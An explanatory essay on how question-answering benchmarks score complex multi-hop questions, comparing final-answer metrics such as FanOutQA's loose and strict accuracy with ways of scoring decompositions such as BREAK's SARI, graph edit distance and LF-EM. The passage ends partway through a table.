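# Scoring Question Decompositions: Final Answers Only, or the Sub-Questions Too

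## Complex questions, decompositions and what can be scored

Question answering is the branch of natural language processing in which a program receives a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known correct answers. One sentence in one document is enough to answer a simple question such as "Who was the first president of the United States?", and there is little to score besides the answer. A complex question requires several facts, usually from more than one document. A system that works through one also produces smaller questions, answers to them, searches and retrieved pages, and the benchmark's designers have to decide which of these to score.

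Many papers call complex questions "multi-hop" questions. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, define the term formally. Given a question *q* and a collection *C* of texts available for answering it, the task is multi-hop if two or more texts in *C* jointly entail that *a* is the answer to *q*. A reasoning chain is an ordering of those texts in which each leads to the next and the last leads to *a*, and each step along the chain is a hop. According to the survey, "hop" is a loose word, since for some datasets it means moving between documents and for others moving between sections of one long document.

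A decomposition is a set of simpler sub-questions, with their order and dependencies, whose answers together yield the answer to the complex question. The answer to a sub-question is a sub-answer, and the answer to the complex question is the final answer. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built the *MuSiQue* benchmark by joining single-hop questions together. *ConRAG* (2026) quotes one of its questions, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" It splits into "Where did Billy Giles die?" and "What currency do people use in #1?", where "#1" stands for the answer to the first sub-question. Such placeholders are a common notation for dependencies. Here the second sub-question depends on the first because nobody can look up the currency before knowing the place.

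### The first and third presidents

Were the first and third US presidents born in the same state? Yes, George Washington and Thomas Jefferson were both born in Virginia. One way to answer the question, decomposition A, is to identify the two presidents and then find where each was born.

1. Who was the first US president? (George Washington)
2. Who was the third US president? (Thomas Jefferson)
3. In which state was #1 born? (Virginia)
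4. In which state was #2 born? (Virginia)
5. Are #3 and #4 the same? (Yes)

Decomposition B goes through the state.

1. Which US presidents were born in Virginia, and what was each one's number in office? (Eight men, among them Washington, 1st, and Jefferson, 3rd)
2. Are the first and third presidents both in #1? (Yes)

B begins with a guess that Virginia is the state to try, but its logic is still sound. If both men are on the list, the answer is yes, and if exactly one is, the answer is no. The system would have to try another state only if both were missing. So both decompositions are valid, and they share almost no sub-questions. Even their last steps differ, since A compares two states and B looks for two people on a list. A may need four lookups where B needs a single page, so the number of hops depends partly on which documents exist. Mavi and colleagues warn dataset makers that a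 question meant to need two texts may be answerable from a third text alone.

Suppose a third system follows decomposition A but answers the second sub-question with James Madison, the fourth president. Madison was also born in Virginia, so the system gets "Virginia" at step 4, finds that the two states match, and answers "yes". This is an unsupported correct answer, a correct final answer that a system reaches through a wrong or missing step. The sub-answer at step 4 is also the right word, although it is about the wrong man.

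An error in one step of a chain often reaches the final answer. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes a model that was asked for the birth date of the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier*. It named Keith Parkinson instead of Larry Elmore, looked up Parkinson's birthday correctly, and returned 1958 instead of 1948. Two people seldom share a birth date, so naming the wrong person usually makes the answer wrong. The same mistake would be less likely to change the answer if the question asked for a birth state, which people share much more often, and less likely still if it were a yes-or-no question about states.

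### Systems that choose their own searches

A fixed program could carry out any of these three runs by splitting the question, fetching a page for each part and combining the results. In agentic question answering, the model decides what to search for, read and ask next. Most such systems grew out of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches texts and a language model uses them to write its answer. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, distinguish pipelines from agents by who controls the order of events. The designer of a pipeline sets the order in advance, even if steps repeat, so searching several times does not by itself make a system agentic. An agent decides as it works whether to search, what to search for and how many times.

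*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) defines the loop formally. The system keeps a working memory that starts with only the user's question. At each step the model uses the memory to pick an action: search, reason, use some other tool, or stop. A search adds the retrieved text to the memory, and a reasoning step adds its conclusion. This repeats, up to a maximum number of steps, until the model picks "stop" and writes the final answer from the memory. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 423 hard web-search questions in 13 languages, allows up to 25 steps in its standard set-up.

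An agent of this sort doesn't have to write a plan first. Its sub-questions may appear only one at a time, as search queries, and it can switch from A to B partway through if the search results include a list of presidents by birthplace. The evaluator gets the trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of the system's written reasoning, searches, retrieved texts and answers on one question. The evaluator can also interrupt the run. *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a probe that prompts the model after every round for its current answer to the original question. The paper calls this an "intermediate answer", but other papers use that phrase for sub-answers. After one search, for example, the presidents agent might have "George Washington" as a sub-answer and "probably yes" as its current answer to the whole question.

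### Five objects of scoring

The three runs on the presidents question produce the following.

| | Decomposition A | Decomposition B | A, with Madison by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sub-answers | Washington; Jefferson; Virginia; Virginia; yes | List of eight presidents; yes | Washington; Madison; Virginia; Virginia; yes |
| Sub-questions as a plan | Identify both men, find both states, compare | List the presidents born in Virginia, check for both | Same as A |
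| Evidence retrieved | Pages on Washington and Jefferson | A list of presidents by birthplace | Pages on Washington and Madison |

An evaluator can mark any row. The final answer is the same in all three columns. The Madison mistake shows up in the sub-answers, at one place out of five, but not in the plan, because the third system asked all the right sub-questions and answered one incorrectly. The evidence differs in every column, so the evaluator needs to consider whether the pages support the claims. B's list supports the answer although it includes neither of A's pages, while a page on Madison cannot support a claim about the third president.

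The fifth object is the whole trajectory, which includes everything in the table plus the order of events, the reasoning between searches, the repeated or useless queries, and the point at which the agent stopped. *Reading is not Reasoning* (2026), for example, has a language model rate each trajectory from 0 to 2 on five points: whether the agent used the evidence it had, whether it avoided confusing people or relations, whether each query sought a missing fact, whether it stopped at the right time, and whether the retrieved texts support the answer. The grader may not use outside knowledge to decide whether the final answer is correct. The Madison run would presumably lose marks for confusing two people, if the confusion was evident from the retrieved pages.

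### Marking an answer

Final answers and sub-answers are short pieces of text, usually scored with measures that come from reading-comprehension tests. *SQuAD* (2016), an influential benchmark for reading comprehension, uses two. Exact match gives credit only if the system's answer is identical to a stored reference answer, while token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The scoring program normalises both texts before comparing them. In the version that *BOS Summary* (2026) describes, it converts them to lower case, removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces.

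Exact match is enough to score a final answer of "yes", but a correct sub-answer can be worded differently from the reference. Suppose the reference answer for Jefferson's birth state is "Virginia" and the system writes "the Colony of Virginia", as it was in 1743. After normalisation, the system's answer has three words (tokens), "colony of virginia", and the reference has one, "virginia", which appears in both.

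- Precision, the shared tokens as a fraction of the system's tokens: P = 1/3
- Recall, the shared tokens as a fraction of the reference tokens: R = 1/1 = 1
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5

Exact match gives this answer 0. If the system instead writes "West Virginia", which is a different state and wrong, precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67, which is higher than the correct answer's F1. Storing extra references helps when a correct answer scores too low. As *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) explains, a system's F1 on a question is its best score against any of the reference answers, so a benchmark that also listed "Colony of Virginia" would give that answer 1. The extra reference would not lower the score for "West Virginia".

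People also fall short of full marks on these measures. When *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against those of others, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches arose because one person included a phrase that another left out. Normalisation can also erase a distinction that matters. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a set of Indonesian questions on clinical nutrition, removing the English article "a" turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin", so the two count as an exact match.

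The alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that grades an answer or a step. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the judge a question, the reference answer, the system's answer, the source passage and six worked examples, and ask it to reply "correct" or "incorrect". They compared the results with human labels on 1,288 answers. The best of their three judges had an average correlation of 0.85 with the human labels, compared with 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1. No cut-off they tried for F1 raised its correlation above about 0.45. A judge can treat "two" and "2" as the same answer, which is one reason Zhu, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used one in *FanOutQA*.

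Judges make mistakes. The judges Ho and colleagues used had trouble with job titles, and in *ListQA* (2026), where answers are lists, the judge agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 items. Mistakes seem less likely when answers are short and unambiguous. With such answers, Aji and colleagues found that swapping the judge changed a system's accuracy by at most 0.80 percentage points.

The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of system. In *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026), GPT-5 scored 48.4 by exact match, 59.0 by F1 and 70.0 by an LLM judge for the same runs on two-hop questions where one answer leads to the next.

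### Why benchmarks store reference decompositions

Many benchmarks keep a reference decomposition, also called the gold decomposition, with each question. A human annotator usually wrote it, and producing the question or the answer often required it. To build *MuSiQue*, Trivedi and colleagues joined two questions when the answer to one was a named entity in the other. According to *ConRAG*, they kept the result only if no sub-question could be answered without the answer before it. Each *MuSiQue* question therefore comes with its sub-questions, their answers and one supporting paragraph per hop. In *MoNaCo* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025), the questions came first and were too big for one person to answer, so workers answered the pieces separately. Aji and colleagues ask each question writer for a short solution trace and the exact location of the evidence, and a second annotator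 checks the item. They treat the trace as one sufficient path, not necessarily the only one.

Reference decompositions are also used as training data. A system that learns only from whether its final answer was right gets no information about which of its searches helped. *APEX-Searcher* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used 10,473 *MuSiQue* examples to train a model to plan, rewarding it according to how well its sub-questions covered the human ones. *PiCA* (2026) instead gives a language model the reference sub-questions and sub-answers and has it mark each step of a search trajectory plus or minus. If the final answer is wrong, the model is instructed to mark at least one step minus.

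The remaining use is diagnosis. You and colleagues built their 1,305 questions hop by hop and kept the question at each level, so that a researcher can see how far along the chain an agent got. They also compared the number of steps in successful and failed runs. On four-hop questions of the same chained type, GPT-5 averaged 4.48 steps when it was right and 8.25 when it was wrong, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.17 when right and 2.76 when wrong. GPT-5 wandered when it failed and DeepSeek-R1 stopped too early, but a score based only on the final answer doesn't distinguish the two failures.

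## The argument for scoring only the final answer

In *FanOutQA*, Zhu and colleagues collected a human decomposition for every question but scored only models' final answers, because one question may have several valid decompositions. This is a good reason not to compare a system's sub-questions with a single stored set, but it does not show that a benchmark should ignore the steps altogether. Whether to score the steps also depends on what the benchmark claims to measure.

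### The FanOutQA benchmark

A fan-out question asks about every item on a list, so a system has to find the list and then look up each item. One example asks for the lengths of the top five songs on Billboard's year-end chart for 2022. Zhu and colleagues recruited 379 students at a US university to write the questions for extra credit during one week in November 2023. Each question had to draw on at least five Wikipedia articles, and the students had to break it into sub-questions that could each be answered from a single article.

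The students submitted 1,418 questions. For each one, the researchers retrieved the 30 most similar Wikipedia articles and dropped the question if a single article contained all the sub-answers. They also used GPT-4 to flag questions with no single objective answer, such as "What are five inventions in the Industrial Revolution?", and reviewed these by hand. After filtering, they had 1,034 questions and 7,305 sub-questions, about seven per question.

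Zhu and colleagues published everything for the 310 development questions but withheld the answers and decompositions for the 724 test questions. The only test data they published were the questions and the list of articles that each human decomposition used. Outside researchers therefore can't compare a system's sub-questions with the human ones on the test set, but they can check whether the system opened the listed articles.

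The benchmark has three settings.

- Closed book: the model gets only the question and answers from memory.
- Open book: the model can search a saved copy of Wikipedia over several rounds.
- Evidence provided: the model gets the question and the articles from the human decomposition, which average 172,000 tokens per question.

Two of the measures are specific to this dataset. Let *R* be the list of reference strings for a question and *g* the text that the model generated. The scoring program first reduces words to their dictionary forms and removes punctuation and very common words from both. Then:

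- Loose(*R*, *g*) = (number of strings in *R* that occur in *g*) / (number of strings in *R*)
- Strict(*R*, *g*) = 1 if Loose(*R*, *g*) = 1, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the reference strings for the Billboard question are the five song lengths, 3:58, 2:43, 2:21, 3:44 and 3:27. A system gets the first four right and gives 3:47 for the last. Its loose accuracy is 4/5 = 0.8 and its strict accuracy is 0. Over a whole test set, loose accuracy is the average share of reference strings found, and strict accuracy is the share of questions with no string missing.

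### From several decompositions to one score

Zhu and colleagues say in their conclusion that their main goal was to evaluate answers to the complex questions. They did not measure how similar a model's strategy was to the human one because "there may be multiple valid decompositions."

1. A complex question can have several valid decompositions.
2. The dataset stores one of them.
3. A system's distance from the stored decomposition is therefore not a measure of quality.
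4. The correct final answer is the same under every valid strategy.
5. So the benchmark should score only the final answer.

The students' instructions said that a question might have more than one valid strategy and told the writer to "use the one that is most intuitive to you", so each decomposition in the dataset reflects one student's preference.

One of the questions asks for the area of a city. To identify the city, a system has to find the main actor from *How I Met Your Mother* who went on to host the Academy Awards, then that actor's partner, then the partner's university. The first steps in the stored decomposition are to list the cast and check which of them hosted the awards. A system could just as well start from the list of hosts and look for a cast member. Both routes lead to Neil Patrick Harris, then follow the same steps through David Burtka, the University of Michigan and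 Ann Arbor to the answer of 73.35 square kilometres.

Valid decompositions differ more for some questions than for others. Any system answering the Billboard question needs the five songs and their lengths, though it may find several of them on one page. So the argument is probably weaker for fan-out questions like this one than for the question about the first and third presidents, where decompositions A and B share almost no sub-questions.

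The presidents question shows why distance from the reference is a poor measure. If the dataset stored decomposition A, decomposition B would score close to zero for similarity despite being valid. The run that mistook Madison for the third president would get full marks, since it asked exactly the reference sub-questions. Similarity still has some use, because a plan that matches a valid reference is itself valid, but a low score could mean either a bad plan or a different good one.

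Every valid strategy reaches the same final answer only if the question has one answer and the source doesn't change. FanOutQA's filters and saved copy of Wikipedia mostly ensure this. For example, one question is about the ages of the five most-followed people on Instagram, and the saved copy fixes both the list and the ages.

Two articles can still give different figures for the same thing. Another question asks how many Nobel laureates each of four Ivy League universities has, and its reference answer takes the counts from the universities' own articles. A single list of laureates by university might use a different rule for who counts as affiliated and give different totals. The filter would not remove this question, because it removes a question only when another article contains the same sub-answers. A system that used such a list would lose marks even though its strategy was reasonable.

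### What the argument leaves open

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises rule out scoring a system by its similarity to a single reference decomposition. An evaluator could still check whether each sub-answer is true, whether the retrieved pages support it, or whether each search was useful, because none of these checks requires the reference decomposition to be the only valid one.

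Researchers already judge how agents split up a task without using a reference decomposition. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) includes one such prompt, for an LLM judge of agents that can hand parts of a task to sub-agents. The judge passes a sub-task only if its answer is correct and any further delegation was useful and efficient, so it can fail an agent that split the work badly even when the answer is right.

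*ReDel* (Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2024), written by three of FanOutQA's four authors, also scored steps on that benchmark. It tested a system in which one agent can create others and delegate work to them, and checked the logs for two kinds of failure. An agent "overcommits" when it attempts too large a task alone, which the paper counted as any run with two or fewer agents. An agent "undercommits" when it passes the whole task on without doing any work, counted as a chain of three or more agents with no branching. With GPT-4o, 22.7% of FanOutQA runs counted as overcommitment and 11.3% as undercommitment. These rules are crude, since a run with two agents may be sensible, but they allow for any number of valid decompositions.

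The argument also depends on the benchmark being presented only as a measure of whether systems get final answers right. Zhu and colleagues present it that way when they describe their main goal, but elsewhere they introduce the dataset as a way to evaluate complex reasoning "more fully" and describe the open-book setting as suitable for evaluating multi-hop reasoning and retrieval-augmented generation. A correct final answer is weaker evidence for those broader claims, since it may be unsupported. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, only 83 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 591 correct answers came with a complete chain of evidence.

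In the 2024 results, the best loose accuracy was 47.0% closed-book, by Mixtral-8x7B, and 47.1% open-book, by Claude 2.1. One model did about as well from memory as another did with Wikipedia, and an open-book score alone doesn't show how much a model remembered and how much it looked up.

Comparing a model's final-answer scores across settings recovers some of this information without scoring any steps. GPT-4-turbo's loose accuracy was 46.0% closed book, 47.0% open book and 62.8% with the evidence provided. It gained much more from being given the right articles than from access to a search tool, so its main difficulty was probably finding the evidence or keeping track of it.

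Four of the six models with open-book results scored lower in that setting than from memory, and the researchers had to look beyond the scores to find out why. Retrieved text had filled the models' context windows, which limit how much text a model can take in at once. This pushed out the original question, and the models summarised the last passage they had retrieved. Repeating the question after each search made no significant difference for two of the three models tested. With the question repeated, GPT-4 lost earlier search results instead and ran the same searches again, so it hit a five-minute limit on 33.1% of questions.

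### Cost, objectivity and hidden reasoning

There are also practical reasons to score only final answers, and they apply even to a benchmark whose designers are interested in the steps.

Scoring the steps takes more work and money. *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark for step-by-step evaluation of multi-hop questions, took ten student annotators and 300 person-hours. Zhu and colleagues already had their decompositions, so scoring only final answers saved them marking. With about seven sub-questions per question, scoring every sub-answer as well as the final answer would take about eight judgments instead of one, and they already thought GPT-4 might be too expensive as a judge for many thousands of answers. *ICDAR2026 Competition on Multimodal Reasoning over Documents in Multiple Domains* (2026) also avoids LLM judges, partly because of the computing and financial burden on researchers. Its scoring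 program looks for a strict match and, failing that, counts the single-character changes needed to turn the answer into the reference.

Final answers are also easier to mark objectively. Two people who run the same matching program on "73.35 sq km" get the same result, but they may well disagree about whether a search was useful. For a similar reason, Zhu and colleagues left out domains such as trip planning, where marking an answer requires qualitative judgment.

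A final answer is often the only thing that all the systems produce. In FanOutQA, a closed-book model runs no searches, and a model given the evidence doesn't have to find any articles. The human volunteers recorded which articles they looked at, but nobody asked them to write sub-questions. The benchmark can compare all of them on one scale only by scoring their final answers.

Some developers also keep their systems' reasoning private. FanOutQA's formulas use only the text of the answer, so they can score a system whose searches and reasoning are hidden. A benchmark that scored steps would have to exclude such systems or accept whatever account of their steps they provided.

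OpenAI's BrowseComp, released in 2025, applies the same design to hard web searches. Its questions can take a long search to answer, but the answers are short and easy to check against a reference. Under the official protocol, an LLM judge marks each response correct or incorrect. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers still report progress on search agents mainly by final-answer accuracy on benchmarks such as BrowseComp.

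*ROMA* (2026) prints a judging prompt of this kind. The judge extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with the reference, allowing a small margin of error for numbers. It must not try to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer, and it has no instructions to assess how the system reached its answer. Skipping that assessment matters less when answers are short and specific, because a system is unlikely to guess an obscure name or date correctly.

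Liu and colleagues ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a variant of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. Accuracy ranged from 38.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 74.1% for GLM 5.1. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored almost the same, at 69.2% and 68.6%, but their errors differed. Kimi had already retrieved a document sufficient to work out the answer in 52.0% of its errors, while DeepSeek never found one in most of its errors. Improving Kimi would therefore mainly require better reading, and improving DeepSeek better search.

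### When the final answer is a list

Final-answer scoring is harder to distinguish from step scoring when the final answer is a list of sub-answers. According to *PEEK* (2026), most answers to FanOutQA's development questions are structured, for example as dictionaries that pair each entity with a value. The Billboard answer pairs each song with its length, so it contains the answer to every sub-question. A system that gets one length wrong loses a fifth of the marks, much as it would if the benchmark scored the five lookups separately.

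An agent gets no such credit on a question that combines the sub-answers into one number. Zhu and colleagues' poster for the benchmark includes a question that asks for the total number of employees in the world's five largest banks, with a reference answer of 1,604,898. Suppose an agent identifies all five banks and finds the right figure for four of them but misreads the fifth. Its total is wrong, so both loose and strict accuracy are 0. If the question had asked for the number of employees at *each* bank, the same figures would have earned a loose accuracy of 0.8. A system's average loose accuracy therefore depends partly on how many questions ask for lists and how many ask for totals.

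Loose accuracy is also a rough measure of sub-answers, because the formula checks only that each reference string occurs somewhere in the output. In the Instagram question, Cristiano Ronaldo is 38 and Lionel Messi is 36. A system that swaps their ages still includes both strings and gets full marks for them. Taken literally, the formula would also match the "3" for Dartmouth's Nobel laureates to the "103" for Columbia's. It doesn't penalise added wrong material, and the paper acknowledges that most of its measures favour recall over precision.

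Some benchmarks score a structured answer at several levels. *InfoSeeker* (2026) reports results on WideSearch, where systems fill in tables. OpenAI's o3 produced a completely correct table 4.5% of the time, but its F1 was 34.0 for rows and 52.6 for individual items. All three scores use only the final answer, and the item score shows that much of the work behind the failed tables was right.

The level of scoring can also affect how systems compare. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scores models on 615 questions under a "Standard" rule and a stricter "Complete Answer" rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets 88.4% under "Standard" and 49.6% under "Complete Answer". GPT-5 leads Gemini 3 Flash Preview by 3.3 percentage points under "Standard" (84.9% to 81.6%), but by 14.5 points under "Complete Answer" (46.5% to 32.0%).

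### Errors in marking final answers

FanOutQA's human results show how much error marking can introduce. Zhu and colleagues gave 14 volunteers access to Wikipedia and asked them to answer ten questions each. They scored 68.5% by loose accuracy, 45.2% by the GPT-4 judge and 84.7% when the researchers marked the answers by hand.

The judge's score is low because it gives no partial credit. The judge sorts each answer into one of six categories, three of which earn a mark: answers with all the details of the reference, answers with those details and more, and answers whose differences from the reference don't matter. A correct but incomplete answer earns 0, the same as a wrong one. A volunteer who found only four of five song lengths would get 0 from the judge and 0.8 by loose accuracy. Loose accuracy gives partial credit but doesn't recognize misspelled answers or equivalent expressions such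 as "1 trillion" and "1000 billion". Marking by hand avoided both problems, and Zhu and colleagues treat the resulting score as an upper bound on human performance.

They also used ROUGE, which measures overlap in words and phrases, and BLEURT, a trained model that rates how similar two texts are. These are some of the open-book results, multiplied by 100.

| | Loose | Strict | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | GPT-4 judge |
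|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 68.5 | 28.9 | 34.4 | 41.3 | 45.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 47.1 | 8.6 | 29.5 | 48.5 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 47.0 | 10.9 | 35.6 | 48.7 | 26.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.0 | 6.4 | 15.7 | 44.3 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4 | 31.5 | 5.7 | 20.8 | 42.7 | 16.4 |

The volunteers score well above the models on loose accuracy, strict accuracy and the judge's scores, but below every model in the table on BLEURT. Llama 2 scores higher than GPT-4 on loose accuracy but lower with the judge. Every column scores the same final answers, so differences in how the systems decomposed the questions can't explain these reversals.

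Marking errors also distort the comparison between people and models. The paper's introduction contrasts 85% for humans with less than 50% for the best models, but the human figure comes from marking by hand and the model figures from automatic scoring. When both were scored by loose accuracy, the volunteers beat the best open-book model by 21.4 points. The volunteers' manual score was 16.2 points higher than their loose score, a difference about three-quarters as large as that gap. Nobody marked the models' answers by hand, so it isn't clear how much their scores would have risen.

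Other tasks are at least as sensitive to the marking rule. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), average F1 on one group of tasks rises from 20.7 under strict matching to 42.7 under medium and 71.3 under lenient matching. Many answers that failed strict matching had the right information in different wording or with extra detail.

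The models in the table are now outdated. Later in 2024, Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch tested GPT-4o on a sample of FanOutQA questions. Working alone, it scored 65.0% by loose accuracy and 39.4% by the judge. When it could delegate to other agents, it scored 68.7% and 49.4%, about the same as the human volunteers under automatic marking. *When Thoughts Meet Facts* (Jeong, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses F1 instead, so its scores aren't comparable with these. In that paper, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 scored 63 to 72 with the relevant documents and still scored 44 to 49 without any documents.

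## Comparing a model's sub-questions with a human decomposition

Strategy similarity measures how closely a system's decomposition matches the reference decomposition. Zhu and colleagues left it out of FanOutQA without testing how often valid decompositions differ, or in what way. A better scoring program can ignore differences in wording, but differences in strategy are harder to handle. Other researchers have collected evidence on both kinds of difference.

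### BREAK and its notation

*BREAK It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020) treats decomposition as a task of its own. Its dataset, BREAK, has 83,978 questions from ten existing datasets about databases, images and texts. A model writes a decomposition of each question without seeing the database, image or text that the question is about. It never answers the question, so there is no final answer to score.

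The decompositions use a notation called Question Decomposition Meaning Representation (QDMR), which is modeled on the structure of database query languages. Each step performs one of 13 operations, such as selecting a set of things, filtering it, counting it or comparing two results. Paid workers wrote the steps in ordinary language, but they could use only words from the question, inflections of those words, a short list of function words such as "if" and "for each", and references to earlier steps. Experts reviewed a sample of 500 decompositions and judged 97.4% of them correct.

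Wolfson and colleagues give two decompositions of one of the questions, a request for "all the flights from Atlanta to Baltimore on any airline on Thursday".

| Step | First decomposition | Second decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | flights | flights from Atlanta to Baltimore |
| 2 | #1 from Atlanta | #1 on any airline |
| 3 | #2 to Baltimore | #2 on Thursday |
| 4 | #3 on Thursday | |
| 5 | #4 from any airline | |

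The second decomposition is coarser because it combines the first three steps into one. It also handles the airline before the day and uses "on any airline" instead of "from any airline". Despite these differences, both decompositions would return the same flights.

The two decompositions of "How many objects other than cylinders are there?" differ in strategy. The reference removes the cylinders from the set of objects and counts what is left. A model that Wolfson and colleagues trained counted all the objects, counted the cylinders, and subtracted the second number from the first. If there are seven objects and three of them are cylinders, both methods give four. The methods agree only because every cylinder is an object, and a program that compares the steps doesn't have that information.

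### Exact match, SARI and graph edit distance

Wolfson and colleagues used three main measures to compare a model's decomposition with the reference.

- Exact match is 1 if the two decompositions are identical and 0 otherwise.
- SARI comes from research on text simplification. It treats a decomposition as an edited version of the question, and compares the phrases of one to four words that the model added, kept and deleted with those that the reference added, kept and deleted. SARI = (F1 for added phrases + F1 for kept phrases + precision for deleted phrases) / 3.
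- Graph edit distance treats each step as a node in a graph, with an arrow to every later step that refers to it. The distance is the cost of the cheapest set of edits that turns one graph into the other, divided by the size of the larger graph. Adding or removing a node or an arrow costs 1. Replacing one step's text with another's costs 1 minus the share of words that the two steps have in common. A lower distance is better.

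The cylinders question is small enough to work through by hand. It helps to add an invented third decomposition that is wrong.

| Step | Reference | Model's version | Wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | objects | objects | objects |
| 2 | cylinders | cylinders | cylinders |
| 3 | #1 besides #2 | number of #1 | #1 besides #2 |
| 4 | number of #3 | number of #2 | number of #2 |
| 5 | | difference of #3 and #4 | |

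The wrong version differs from the reference by a single digit. It counts the cylinders instead of the other objects, so it would answer three instead of four.

For brevity, this SARI calculation uses only single words and counts each word once. All three decompositions keep "objects" and "cylinders" from the question and delete its other six words, so both candidates score 1 for the kept and deleted parts. The reference adds six words: "#1", "besides", "#2", "number", "of" and "#3". The model's version adds eight, including five of those six.

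- Model's version: P = 5/8, R = 5/6, F1 = 0.71, and SARI = (0.71 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.90
- Wrong version, which adds five of the six words and nothing else: P = 1, R = 5/6, F1 = 0.91, and SARI = (0.91 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.97

In this graph edit distance calculation, a graph's size is its number of nodes plus its number of arrows, and the share of common words is the number of shared words divided by the length of the longer step. The reference has four nodes and three arrows, and the model's version has five nodes and four arrows. The smallest set of edits that turns the reference into the model's version adds one node, removes one arrow, adds two arrows and rewrites two steps. The node and arrow edits add 4 to the total. Rewriting "#1 besides #2" as "number of #1" adds 2/3, and rewriting "number of #3" as "difference of #3 and #4" adds 3/5. The distance is 5.27 / 9 = 0.59. The wrong version needs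 one arrow removed, one added and one word changed, so its distance is 2.33 / 7 = 0.33.

| | Right strategy? | Exact match | SARI | Graph edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's version | Yes | 0 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Wrong version | No | 0 | 0.97 | 0.33 |

Exact match gives neither decomposition credit, and the other two measures score the wrong one higher. Wolfson and colleagues also tried a variant of graph edit distance that can merge and split nodes, which would help with the flights example. It takes so long to compute that they used it only on graphs of up to five nodes, and it has no operation that turns one strategy into another.

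### How many correct decompositions exact match missed

Wolfson and colleagues checked 100 predictions by hand to see how well the scores reflected quality. The predictions came from their best model, CopyNet, a neural network that can copy words from the question into its output. Half were ordinary decompositions and half were "high-level" ones, which are coarser and leave a long phrase such as "company that Kyle York is the Chief Strategy Officer of" in one step.

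| | Identical to the reference | Equivalent but not identical | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decompositions | 24% | 30% | 46% |
| High-level decompositions | 8% | 46% | 46% |

The model was right 54% of the time in both halves. Exact match would credit fewer than half of the correct ordinary decompositions and about one in seven of the correct high-level ones. Each percentage is based on about 50 predictions, but the shortfall is large enough that a bigger sample probably wouldn't remove it.

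Many of the misses came from differences in wording, not strategy. In the Kyle York question, the reference sub-question is "corporation that acquired #1 in 2016", and the model wrote "corporation in 2016 that #1 was acquired by". BREAK's restricted vocabulary leaves little room for such differences, so free-text sub-questions, such as those in FanOutQA or in an agent's search queries, would presumably match a reference even less often.

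Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the unmatched decompositions were useful. Wolfson and colleagues used decompositions to search for evidence on HotpotQA, a benchmark of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia. A question-answering model had an F1 of 43.3 when it searched with the original question, 49.3 with CopyNet's decompositions and 52.4 with human ones. CopyNet's decompositions therefore improved F1 by about two-thirds as much as the human ones did, although only about 8% of its high-level decompositions matched the reference exactly.

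### Merging and reordering the steps first

If most of the differences are superficial, a program could remove them before comparing the decompositions. *Question Decomposition with Dependency Graphs* (Hasson and Berant, 2021) proposed such a measure, LF-EM, which has four stages and looks for an exact match between "logical forms" instead of texts.

1. Convert each step to an operation and its arguments. "Return #1 from Toronto" becomes a filter that applies the condition "from Toronto" to #1.
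2. Remove uninformative words, such as prepositions, and replace synonyms with one standard word, so that "elevation" and "height" count as the same.
3. Merge chains of filters into one step, and merge a filter into the selection that it follows.
4. Put the steps in a standard order. A step that refers to no other step is in layer 0, and any other step is one layer above the highest step it refers to. Within a layer, the order is alphabetical.

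Under these rules, the two flights decompositions should match, because merging removes the difference in granularity, order no longer matters, and "on" and "from" disappear.

Hasson and Berant tested LF-EM on 50 predictions from a newer version of CopyNet. It credited 26 of them (52%), compared with 20 (40%) for BREAK's official metric at the time, which tidies up the text by simpler rules before looking for an exact match. By the researchers' own judgement, neither measure credited a wrong decomposition.

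LF-EM still seems able to give credit to a wrong decomposition. After merging, it treats the words in an argument as an unordered set, so "flights from Atlanta to Baltimore" and "flights from Baltimore to Atlanta" would apparently become the same step. A model that copies its words from the question will seldom swap the two cities, which may be why the problem didn't appear in a sample of 50.

LF-EM also still marks some correct decompositions as wrong. Hasson and Berant manually checked 30 predictions that LF-EM had marked wrong from each of three models. The last column below gives an estimate of each model's score with the wrongly failed predictions added back, assuming these samples are representative.

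| | LF-EM | "Errors" that were in fact correct | Estimated true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyNet with BERT, which writes the steps as text | 47.4% | 70.0% | 84% |
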